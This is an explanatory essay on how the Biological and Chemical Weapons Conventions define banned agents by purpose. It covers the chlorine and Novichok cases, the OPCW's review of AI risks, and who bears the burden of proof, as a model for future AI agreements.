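# Banning AI Work by Its Purpose: The General Purpose Criterion as a Model for AI Agreements

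## What is a purpose-based prohibition, and how does it differ from banning an object?

The general purpose criterion is the rule that defines a weapon in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Under this rule, a germ or toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers and diplomats use the phrase as a label, but it appears in neither treaty. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and had 189 member states in 2025. The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and has 193.

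A purpose-based prohibition bans an activity or a thing according to what it is for. An object-based prohibition bans a defined thing or act, whatever the reason for it. The difference matters most for things that are dual use, meaning usable for both permitted and prohibited ends. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and in 1915 the German army released it at Ypres to suffocate soldiers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual use, so a government that wanted to stop some AI work without giving up the rest would face much the same drafting problem as the diplomats who wrote purpose-based weapons treaties.

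### The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention

In Article I of the BWC, each member state undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the things the article describes. The list omits "use" because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of germ weapons in war. Tuzmukhamedov writes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, his 2021 introductory note for the United Nations, that member states have since agreed at several review conferences that hostile use also breaches Article I. He takes "never in any circumstances" to mean that the promise does not depend on what other states do, so a state that suffers a germ attack may not build germ weapons in reply.

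The class of things covered comes next: "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It names no specific organism. Toxins are poisons that living things make, and unlike germs they cannot reproduce. Chemists can synthesise some toxins, so without the words "whatever their origin or method of production" a state could argue that a laboratory copy fell outside the ban.

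Read alone, this class would include the cultures in every hospital laboratory. The next phrase narrows it by limiting the ban to agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". Prophylactic purposes concern the prevention of disease, as with vaccines. Protective purposes include, in Tuzmukhamedov's account, the design of protective gear and filtration systems. The treaty has no general definition of "peaceful purposes". Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion, and the three elements work as one test. A laboratory testing a vaccine could justify a small culture of anthrax bacteria but not several tonnes.

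The BWC gives no figure for how much is too much. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), a study of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out that a British draft with nearly the same phrase seemed to imply a quantitative limit without stating one. The word "intended" is also absent from this part of the article. The test is whether a justification exists, which an outsider can at least try to judge by comparing the stock with the explanation for it.

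Article I also bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The ban applies to any quantity, even a single bomb designed to spread plague.

### The wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention

States that join the CWC promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make no military preparations for using them, and to help nobody else do any of this. The scope of these promises depends on the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II(1)(a).

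The provision starts with a very wide class, "Toxic chemicals and their precursors". A toxic chemical is any chemical that, by reacting with a living body, "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to people or animals. Because the definition depends on what a chemical can do, it covers a great many ordinary industrial materials. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, which widens the class further. The CWC also lists some chemicals in schedules, but these exist for inspection and do not limit the definition.

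Under the CWC's purpose exception, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Those purposes fall into four groups, ranging from industry and medicine to law enforcement. Unlike the BWC, the CWC refers here to the holder's intent.

The types and quantities test is a check on the holder's claimed intention. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so even a sincere peaceful intention does not protect a stock that is the wrong type or too large for its purpose. In its *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the CWC, the US government gave the example of law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. Police still may not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, because that type of chemical is not consistent with the purpose.

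The order of the clauses matters too. On the US reading, the CWC first defines all toxic chemicals and precursors as chemical weapons, then exempts most of them. The BWC instead includes type, quantity and purpose in a single description of the banned agent. Whether the CWC's order also requires the holder to prove the purpose is disputed.

The drafters chose a different test for hardware. Article II also counts as chemical weapons any munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, together with equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. In the US government's analysis, "directly" means "solely". An empty spray tank built to release nerve gas is a chemical weapon, while an artillery piece or aircraft that could deliver gas among many other things is not. A shell built for gas has hardly any other use, so its design is good evidence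 of its purpose. A drum of industrial chemical gives no such evidence, so the drafters relied on intention and quantity instead.

The CWC does attach a number to purpose in one place, its definition of a chemical weapons production facility. A plant meets the definition if its final stage makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year on the state's territory. The CWC exempts plants with a capacity under one tonne. It also exempts plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, provided the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

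### One chemical, two owners

Suppose a town's water plant and an army munitions unit each hold ten tonnes of chlorine, from the same supplier and in the same type of cylinder. Chlorine is on none of the CWC's schedules, so whether either stock counts as a chemical weapon depends entirely on the treaty's general definition.

Both stocks are toxic chemicals because chlorine can kill. The purpose exception covers the plant's stock, since its managers intend to disinfect drinking water, which is a peaceful purpose. It doesn't cover the unit's stock, because filling shells to fire at enemy troops is not a permitted purpose. The unit's ten tonnes are a chemical weapon even before anyone fills a shell, because Article II applies to chemicals and munitions "together or separately".

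The plant still has to pass the types and quantities test. If it treats 100,000 cubic metres of water a day with two grams of chlorine per cubic metre, it uses 200 kilograms a day, so ten tonnes would last fifty days, which is a sensible reserve. A thousand tonnes would last more than thirteen years. Treating drinking water there would not explain a stock that large, and the managers would need another permitted purpose that did, such as supplying the whole region. Storing any amount of the nerve gas sarin would fail the test, since nobody treats water with it.

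Chlorine held by the military is not automatically a weapon either. If the munitions unit keeps a few cylinders to purify the water in its own barracks, those cylinders are lawful. The US analysis lists fuels, lubricants and cleaners among the military uses of toxic chemicals that the CWC allows. But if the water plant sells a cylinder to officers who want it for shells, the chlorine becomes a weapon because its intended use has changed. Chemical tests would give the same result for both stocks, so an inspector would have to look at the amounts, the records, the equipment nearby and the explanations people gave.

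### Bans on objects

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and which ended in 2019, worked differently. The two states gave up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied whether a missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and whether its owner wanted it for attack or for deterrence. A missile with a range of 450 kilometres stayed lawful, and so did a cruise missile of any range on a ship. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, which inspectors could count.

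Even this treaty depended slightly on purpose, since it covered only missiles that were "weapon-delivery vehicles". But once a side had flight-tested or deployed one missile of a type for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted, so nobody had to find out what a particular missile was for.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is an object-based ban on an act. Its members undertake not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The second half of that phrase is there for explosions that a state calls peaceful. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had run programmes that used nuclear blasts for civil engineering, for example to dig craters or to free natural gas. An exception for such projects would have been hard to police, since a blast under a civil label can also yield knowledge useful for weapons. China argued for an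 exception and in the end settled for a clause that lets a later review conference consider the idea. (The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified.)

SIPRI observed in 1971 that states can absolutely prohibit possession of an object only if it has no civilian use, or if they sacrifice that use for the sake of disarmament. The test ban's drafters made that sacrifice, but gave up little because few people were relying on nuclear excavation. Banning chlorine in the same way would mean giving up far more. An object-based ban also leaves anything just outside its definition unrestricted, as the INF Treaty did with sea-launched missiles. But both sides can check compliance without agreeing about anybody's motives.

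### Where the wording came from

The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, so its drafters had less need to distinguish weapons from medicines. The need became pressing in the late 1960s, when negotiators in Geneva turned to banning production and stocks. In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament on the day he tabled the draft that it would ban producing and possessing biological agents as well as using them, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

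The criterion is recognisable in an early version of the British text, which the historical archive CBW Events reproduces. It covered agents of types and in quantities that had "no independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes". A revision of August 1970, which SIPRI printed in full, added toxins and changed the wording to "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes", dropping "independent". The final BWC inserted "protective". Joseph Godber, another British minister, told Parliament that the treaty covered much the same ground as the 1969 British draft but came directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, according to Hansard (1971).

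The Soviet Union and its allies had first proposed a rival design, which promised to give up chemical and biological "weapons" without defining the word. According to SIPRI, American negotiators objected. If a weapon meant a filled munition, a state could lawfully keep unlimited mustard gas and nerve gas in storage tanks. If it meant the chemical itself, it was unclear what would happen to chlorine and phosgene, which industry needed. Any plain list of banned substances has the same problem, because listing chlorine would stop its use in water treatment, while omitting it would permit chlorine shells.

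Lists also become outdated. Writing about irritant agents such as tear gas, SIPRI warned that technical advances might overtake detailed descriptions of existing weapons unless states set up a procedure to update them. It thought general descriptions were probably more satisfactory, but cautioned that they "may suffer from elasticity when politicians and lawyers attack their interpretation". The US government later gave a similar reason for the CWC's broad definition, which it understood to cover known, unknown and future toxic chemicals.

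SIPRI described a middle course that separated "single purpose" agents, such as nerve gases, which had no civilian use, from "dual purpose" agents, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry used on a large scale. States could ban the single-purpose agents outright and allow the others up to the limit of civil need, perhaps with yearly reports. Sweden had suggested something similar in Geneva. The general purpose criterion reaches roughly the same result in one sentence, because an agent with no peaceful use cannot be justified in any militarily useful quantity. The CWC negotiators kept the criterion when they finished their work two decades later, and the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already has Article II(1)(a) in its final form.

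### AI terms, and why one system can serve opposite ends

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and much less from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. During training, developers run the model on a huge collection of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the model's outputs closer to the wanted ones. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next piece of a text. After millions of repetitions, it can write, translate, answer questions and produce software.

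Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. For the largest models the count is above 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task or behaviour, and it usually needs only a small fraction of the original compute. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes to write better discharge letters, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for help with a crime.

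A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The general purpose criterion is unrelated, despite the similar name. In the treaties, "general purpose" means that a ban covers every purpose except the permitted ones.

Such a model is dual use for a reason similar to chlorine's. Chlorine's reactivity destroys bacteria in a reservoir and also damages lungs, and no supplier can sell one effect without the other. A model that is good at finding security flaws in software can help a company's staff repair them or help a criminal break in. Until a flaw is found, both users may type identical requests and receive identical answers, and they differ in what they do next. Similarly, in biology, a model that predicts which changes would make a toxin less harmful needs a good deal of information about which changes would make it more harmful.

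The resemblance is limited because a general-purpose model may answer millions of people on the same day, and their purposes may differ as much as those of the water plant and the munitions unit. A cylinder of chlorine has one owner at a time, who normally has one use for it.

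## What has defining weapons by purpose achieved?

The best evidence for defining weapons by purpose comes from attacks with two chemicals that were on no treaty list. Syrian government forces dropped chlorine on opposition-held areas, and in 2018 attackers put a Soviet-designed nerve agent on a door handle in the English city of Salisbury. The CWC's definition already covered both chemicals, so governments could call them weapons without amending the treaty. But the definition did not prevent the attacks, and specialists have complained since the CWC's early years that the people who implement it focus mainly on lists.

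### What the schedules are for

The CWC combines its purpose-based definition with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what member states must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and which plants its inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no civilian uses, such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, including thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also be turned into sulfur mustard. Schedule 3 covers less risky chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

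A chemical's place on a schedule does not determine whether a stock of it is a weapon. A plastics factory can lawfully hold phosgene, which is scheduled, and a shell filled with chlorine is a weapon even though chlorine is unscheduled. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a NATO workshop, Pearson (2002) wrote that the lists were "never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive".

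Schedule 1 does carry a fixed ceiling, which limits a state to holding one tonne of these chemicals in total and acquiring one tonne in a year. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities that it can justify for those purposes. The ceiling is an object-based rule inside a purpose-based one, because a state that holds two tonnes of sarin breaks it whatever the purpose. The ceiling alone would be weak protection, since about ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult and a tonne contains about a hundred million such doses.

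The amounts for the other chemicals are thresholds for reporting and inspection, and a plant may lawfully exceed them.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any, except under 100 grams made in a laboratory for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
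| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Even the last row does not cover chlorine, because it is an element and contains no carbon. A factory can make any amount of it without declaring it to the OPCW.

The definition also meant that states had to destroy bulk chemicals as well as filled shells. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The purpose test was easier to apply to these stockpiles than to chlorine, because nobody could claim a civilian use for thousands of tonnes of sarin or mustard gas.

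### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. Inspectors were still supervising the removal of its declared stocks in April 2014 when people in northern Syria began reporting chlorine attacks from the air. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that year, with high confidence, that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three places. In March 2015 the UN Security Council passed a resolution condemning any use of toxic chemicals such as chlorine as weapons in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, voted for it.

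In 2016 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on residential buildings in Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a set of briefings for the European Union, lists the Syrian government's repeated use of sarin and chlorine among the notable chemical attacks of recent years. The Syrian government denied responsibility, and Russia disputed the findings on Douma. The dispute was about what had happened and who had done it, and chlorine's absence from the schedules gave neither government a defence.

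The Geneva Protocol, an older treaty that bans the use of poison gas, might also have covered the attacks, but its text concerns war between the states that joined it, and Syria was in a civil war. The CWC has no such limit, and it also made the cylinders illegal as soon as someone set them aside for an attack.

Nobody enforced that part of the ban. Investigators inferred the cylinders' purpose from the fact that helicopters had dropped them. They did not have to tell which chlorine in a warehouse was meant for bombs and which for waterworks. Chlorine attacks continued until at least 2018, four years after the OPCW's first finding. The case supports the claim that a purpose-based definition covers ordinary industrial chemicals used as weapons, but it is poor evidence that inspectors can apply the definition before an attack.

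### Novichok in Salisbury

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Negotiators finished the CWC's schedules in 1992 without including them, and some people thought this left a gap in the treaty. More than fifteen years before the Salisbury poisonings, Pearson called that view mistaken, because the CWC covers all toxic chemicals that lack a permitted purpose. Some of the workshop's participants still wanted to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, and thought the negotiators would probably have done so if they had known about them.

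In March 2018 attackers put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, poisoning him and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with a discarded perfume bottle that held the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. Whoever was responsible, the attack could not have had a permitted purpose.

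The CWC's members agreed in November 2019 to add four entries to Schedule 1, covering Novichoks and another group of nerve agents called carbamates. This first change to the lists took effect in June 2020. Novichok weapons were already illegal, but the change placed both groups of agents under the one-tonne ceiling and required governments to declare facilities that make them for protective research. Until then, a government could keep laboratory stocks for that purpose without declaring them.

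Salisbury also shows that the definition has limited effect when nobody finds the chemical. In September 2017, less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had certified the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Reinhold and colleagues point out that the few grams or kilograms needed for an assassination are relatively easy to hide. Preparations for chemical warfare leave many more traces, because an army has to fill munitions, store them and train troops. CWC inspections work best at those stages.

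### Do officials apply the general rule?

Complaints that officials neglect the general rule began in the CWC's first years. Daniel Feakes of the Harvard Sussex Program, a university research group on chemical and biological weapons, made this complaint in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He wrote that the OPCW's staff check declarations and inspect plants, mostly by reference to the schedules, leaving member governments responsible for ensuring that people on their territory make and hold toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Each government has a National Authority responsible for this work, but many of these offices were struggling even to send the OPCW the basic information that the treaty required.

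According to Feakes, several things drew attention away from unscheduled chemicals. Some governments were trying to limit the CWC to the lists. The OPCW's sampling equipment could detect only scheduled chemicals, and states did not have to report transfers of others. Intelligence agencies did much of the monitoring under the general rule, which made governments reluctant to share the results. Some parliaments had passed no law to carry out the CWC, and Feakes warned that a law covering only scheduled chemicals would create "safe havens" where people could make other poisons for use as weapons without fear of punishment.

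Pearson reported similar worries from the NATO workshop, many of whose participants worked for National Authorities. Only about 46 per cent of member states had told the OPCW of criminal laws to enforce the treaty. Participants thought inspectors at ordinary chemical plants should put less weight on proving that no Schedule 1 chemical was present and more on checking whether the plant's products matched its declared purposes. They also noticed that industry was moving towards small, flexible plants, which could fall below the declaration thresholds and still make dangerous chemicals.

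These accounts describe the treaty when it was five years old and had fewer than 150 members, so their figures are a poor guide to national laws today. But the emphasis on listed chemicals came partly from the treaty itself, whose annexes tie most inspections to the lists, or schedules. That emphasis is still a concern in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a working group of 15 experts completed in March 2026 after a year's study. The group suggested using AI to find ways of making nerve agents from unscheduled ingredients, which might expose "blind spots" in the inspection system.

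### AI work that the treaties already forbid

The CWC and the BWC cover weapons work that uses AI, though neither treaty mentions it. As Reinhold and colleagues put it, developing and producing chemical weapons breaches the CWC whether or not AI supports the work. The BWC likewise bans the development of germ weapons by any method. A state that used a model to design a nerve agent for its army, or to plan how to spread one, would break the CWC just as it would if its chemists had done the work without AI.

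The CWC also forbids states to assist, encourage or induce anyone "in any way" to do what it prohibits. In UNIDIR's collection, Feakes noted that this can cover giving equipment or financial or technical help to a chemical weapons programme. On that reading, a government that fine-tuned a chemistry model for another state's weapons programme would breach the treaty even if it never handled a chemical. It is much less clear that publishing a model for anyone to download counts as assistance. Some users might misuse it, but people can also misuse chemistry textbooks, which governments do not treat as prohibited help.

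Because the law judges work by its purpose, two laboratories can run the same calculation and only one of them break the law. The OPCW working group recommended that the organisation's staff explore AI tools for mapping chemicals that resemble known warfare agents, and for finding new ways to make them from uncontrolled ingredients. The staff would use the results to prepare for new threats. A weapons programme would want the same results, and researchers have already used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules as an experiment.

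A state could exploit this overlap. Reinhold and colleagues describe a government that uses shell companies, supposedly developing drugs with AI, as cover for a weapons programme. They add that it could pass off work on incapacitating chemicals as research on tear gas or medicines. In a statement for the Harvard Sussex Program, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, Ghionis (2025) warned the CWC's members about the related risk of "creeping legitimisation", in which some uses of AI gradually make borderline work seem normal.

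The word "develop" also causes difficulty. The main prohibitions in both treaties cover development but do not mention research, and the CWC lists research among its permitted purposes. A state caught designing poisons on a computer could therefore say that it had only done research. The types and quantities test would be of little help, because there is no quantity to measure until somebody makes the chemical. Inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as who paid for the work and what the military planned to do with it.

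### What the OPCW's working group concluded

Much of the OPCW working group's report is about how the organisation could use AI in its own work, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. The group also noted that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal and lie outside the treaty's controls. They are not in its schedules, but the general definition would cover any that someone made as a weapon. Inspectors might still fail to recognise one, because detectors typically compare a sample's signal with a library of known chemicals, which would not include a new agent. Little information is public even about the four groups of agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020, which makes it harder to choose protective equipment and detectors.

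AI may also change where evidence of a weapons effort can be found. Authorities have traditionally watched for purchases of suspicious chemicals and equipment, but a customer of a cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments ordered over the internet, may buy neither. The group cited a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. The group warned that when customers combine these services with AI tools that plan how to make a molecule, monitoring purchases may reveal only part of the evidence.

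New molecules may not be the main danger. Reinhold and colleagues report the argument that existing agents are already toxic enough and fairly easy to make, so a weapons maker would waste resources by inventing and testing others. They think AI might help more with other steps, such as spreading an agent effectively or finding ingredients that export controls miss. The general purpose criterion already covers substitute ingredients, but finding the people who use them is a separate problem.

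### Could a model itself be a chemical weapon?

The CWC's definition gives little support for treating an AI model as a chemical weapon. A model is not a toxic chemical, a precursor, or a munition that releases toxic chemicals. The closest category is equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions. Software written only to control the release of gas from a particular bomb might qualify, although the definition does not say whether equipment includes software. A chemistry model with many lawful uses would not qualify, however much it could help a weapons maker, because nobody designed it specifically for such munitions. The BWC's ban on equipment would not cover it either, for the same reason.

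The treaties therefore restrict what states do with a model but place no limit on having one. The CWC has no schedule of models, and its routine declarations and inspections cover chemicals and the places that make or use them. None of the working group's sixteen recommendations would change the definition. Those on misuse are about awareness and monitoring, and include an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and a set of warning signs that national authorities could look for.

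These proposals also use purpose as a test. One possible warning sign is a request to design highly toxic molecules "without legitimate purpose". The OPCW group also discussed having vendors check a customer's identity and, where appropriate, stated purpose before granting access to advanced tools. It acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so vendors would make such checks only if they chose to or if national law required it.

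## Who has to show what the purpose is?

A customer who has to state a purpose can lie, and so can a government that runs a laboratory. Any purpose-based prohibition therefore raises three questions, which lawyers and diplomats often treat as one. What test does the text set? Who has to produce evidence? Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?

Suppose an army laboratory holds 500 litres of anthrax culture. The BWC allows this only if peaceful purposes justify that type and quantity. The army has only patchy records of a vaccine trial, and a neighbouring state has only a defector's vague account of plans for bombs. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to establish a disputed fact. If the army has to show that the stock is justified, the stock is illegal because the army has not done so, but if the neighbour has to show that it is not justified, the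 army keeps the culture.

A state can also have a duty to answer questions without bearing the burden of proof. A poor answer then raises suspicion but does not put the state in breach.

### What "no justification" requires

On one reading of Article I, the holder must justify its stock, since a stock without a justification is illegal. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, took the treaty to mean that any production or keeping of agents "must be justified". There is also a practical argument for this reading, because the holder knows why it grew the bacteria and has the orders, protocols and results, while an accuser would have to rule out every possible peaceful purpose.

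However, Goldblat thought the requirement was too weak. Members have never agreed how much of an agent a vaccine trial or a detector test needs. They do not have to declare what they hold or what they use it for. A member may therefore have a duty to justify its stock without ever having to show anyone the justification.

On the opposite reading, "no justification" is part of the description of the banned agents, so a state that alleges a breach must prove that the agents fit that description. Article VI supports this reading. It lets any member complain to the UN Security Council, but the complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity". The practice of international courts also supports it, since they normally require a state that asserts a fact to prove it.

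The International Court of Justice has relaxed that practice where one side controls the records. In 2010 it decided Guinea's case against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the detention and expulsion of a businessman. The court reasoned that a government accused of denying someone legal safeguards can usually produce documents showing that it provided them, so the accuser should not have to prove that it did not. The owner of a germ laboratory is in a similar position, but the court has never ruled on a stock of biological agents.

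Many writers call the BWC's definition "intent-based", including Bijl, Cürük and Ding in *The INTENT Framework*, a proposal for judging laboratories. The label makes the accuser's task look harder than the treaty's text does. Goldblat observed that nobody can verify hostile intentions, but the test in Article I is only whether a justification exists. An accuser can make a case without proving intent by showing, for example, that 500 litres is a hundred times what any known vaccine trial needs.

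### What the members have agreed

The BWC's members meet at review conferences about every five years and record by consensus how they understand the treaty, but they have not chosen between the two readings. Their declarations call on a member accused of a breach to give a specific and timely response, but the members have not agreed that a missing or evasive response counts as a breach.

Article V obliges members to consult one another about problems. At the first review conference, in 1980, they agreed that any member could call a consultative meeting open to all. The third conference, in 1991, developed the procedure. Zanders (2022) notes in *Treaties are like Roses* that members also accepted that such a meeting, or any single state, could take a complaint to the Security Council.

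Cuba was the first to use the procedure, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that had ravaged potato crops in the province of Matanzas. The meeting heard both governments but reached no verdict. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) reports that both were satisfied with how it went. Members disagreed about whether the test applied at all. Bijl and colleagues report that Denmark and the Netherlands thought the BWC did not cover insects.

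Evidence is likely to be inconclusive because the BWC has no inspectors. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used germ weapons. The final treaty instead sent complaints to the Security Council, where, as UNIDIR points out, the five permanent members can veto investigations of themselves and their allies. Treaty members have relied on their own resources to judge one another's compliance.

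In practice, the accuser loses when the evidence is inconclusive, whatever the correct reading of Article I. No institution has the authority to declare a stock illegal just because its owner failed to explain it.

### "Except where intended" in the CWC

The CWC gives more support to the view that the holder must prove its purpose. It words the permitted purposes as an exception, and tribunals, including those for international trade, often require the side that relies on an exception to prove that it applies. On that view, a town that holds ten tonnes of chlorine has to show that the chlorine is for treating its water. The counterargument is that the exception is part of the definition of a chemical weapon. Otherwise, every chemical works would be a weapons store until its owner proved the opposite, and the treaty nowhere treats them like that.

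Who must produce evidence under the CWC depends more on its procedures than on its wording. Member states routinely declare many of their chemicals and plants, so inspectors have an account to check. Under Article IX, if one member asks another to clarify a doubt about its compliance, the second has ten days to supply enough information to answer it and explain how that information resolves the matter. The member that asked can also take the question to the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 states, which can demand more information and call in experts.

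Any member can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory. The requesting state must give the information behind its concern. The inspected state has no right to refuse and must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but must then try to resolve the concern by other means.

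The voting rules make an investigation harder to start under the BWC than under the CWC. A BWC investigation needs nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council, and any permanent member can veto it. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

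The CWC does not say what follows if the inspectors cannot tell what a stock was for. The Executive Council reviews their report and considers whether a breach has occurred, but substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, so without enough votes there is no finding. The inspected state has to work hard to show its purpose, but it still gets the benefit of the doubt if the Council makes no finding.

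Members have rarely used these rules. By 2025, none had requested a challenge inspection. In October 2021, 45 states used the clarification procedure to question Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. Russia replied within the deadline, largely with questions of its own, and the states that had asked considered the reply inadequate. A deadline can make a government respond, but someone still has to judge whether the response is adequate.

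### Russia's complaints against the United States and Ukraine

Russia had objected for years to American-funded biological research in former Soviet republics. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it told the Security Council that the US Defense Department was financing and supervising at least thirty laboratories there, which were making the germs behind plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. The United States and Ukraine said that the work protected public health and reduced the risk from dangerous germs. The American ambassador added that Russia itself had taken part in such cooperation for nearly two decades.

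In June Russia asked for a consultative meeting under Article V, only the second in the treaty's history. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) shows that 89 member states met privately in Geneva, without summary records. The three governments presented their cases and 42 states made statements. A few supported Russia, a larger and mostly Western group dismissed the claims, and many others took a cautious position in between.

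Russia partly argued in the terms of Article I. The Russian Foreign Ministry's working paper *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) proposed judging the laboratories' work against the country's actual public health situation. This is a reasonable test, because a medical explanation becomes less convincing if a laboratory studies a disease that hardly occurs in the country and ignores the common ones. The explanation may still hold, since health services also prepare for rare diseases that spread fast or kill many of those infected. The United States and Ukraine answered with detailed presentations, and Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, declared for the US State Department that they had dispelled the allegations. The meeting's report welcomed all three governments' efforts to clarify their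 positions and stated that members had reached no consensus on the outcome.

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI. It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Security Council members, which would investigate and report by the end of November. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

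The abstaining states' reasons are more instructive than the vote count, because these states had to say what an accuser must show before an investigation starts. In the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), Mexico's ambassador said that Article VI requires credible evidence and that Russia had not supplied it. Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to call for an answer. Norway found no "probable cause" to go further. Its officials had read Russia's documents and thought they consisted mostly of Russian assertions and pointed, if anything, to a peaceful purpose.

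China's ambassador said that the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions in Geneva, so a request for an investigation was reasonable. Russia complained that Western governments were deciding in advance what only an investigation could establish.

That complaint has some force in general, though it had little in this case. Opening an investigation should take less evidence than proving a breach, or there would be no point in investigating. Goldblat had warned in 1997 that only a few states have the means to collect evidence about foreign laboratories, so the Council might reject a complaint from a state with a sound suspicion but little or no intelligence service. But the Chinese position would let an accuser keep any programme under investigation for as long as it could think of more questions. Requiring a prima facie case avoids both problems fairly well, provided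 that somebody neutral decides whether the accuser has made one.

No neutral party established the purpose of the disputed work in 2022. Mexico objected that Russia would sit on the commission as both accuser and judge, and that 28 days was too short for the commission's work. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) points out that members had never agreed what kind of proof Article VI requires or how the Council should investigate. The consultative meeting could not settle the matter either, because consensus required both the accuser and the accused to agree.

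The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia replied that the office relied on Ukraine's own yearly declarations and could not check them. Russia was right that the office could not check them, but an unchecked declaration is not evidence of a weapon. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a brief on the dispute, noted that neither the UN nor independent experts had found any sign of non-peaceful work at the laboratories.

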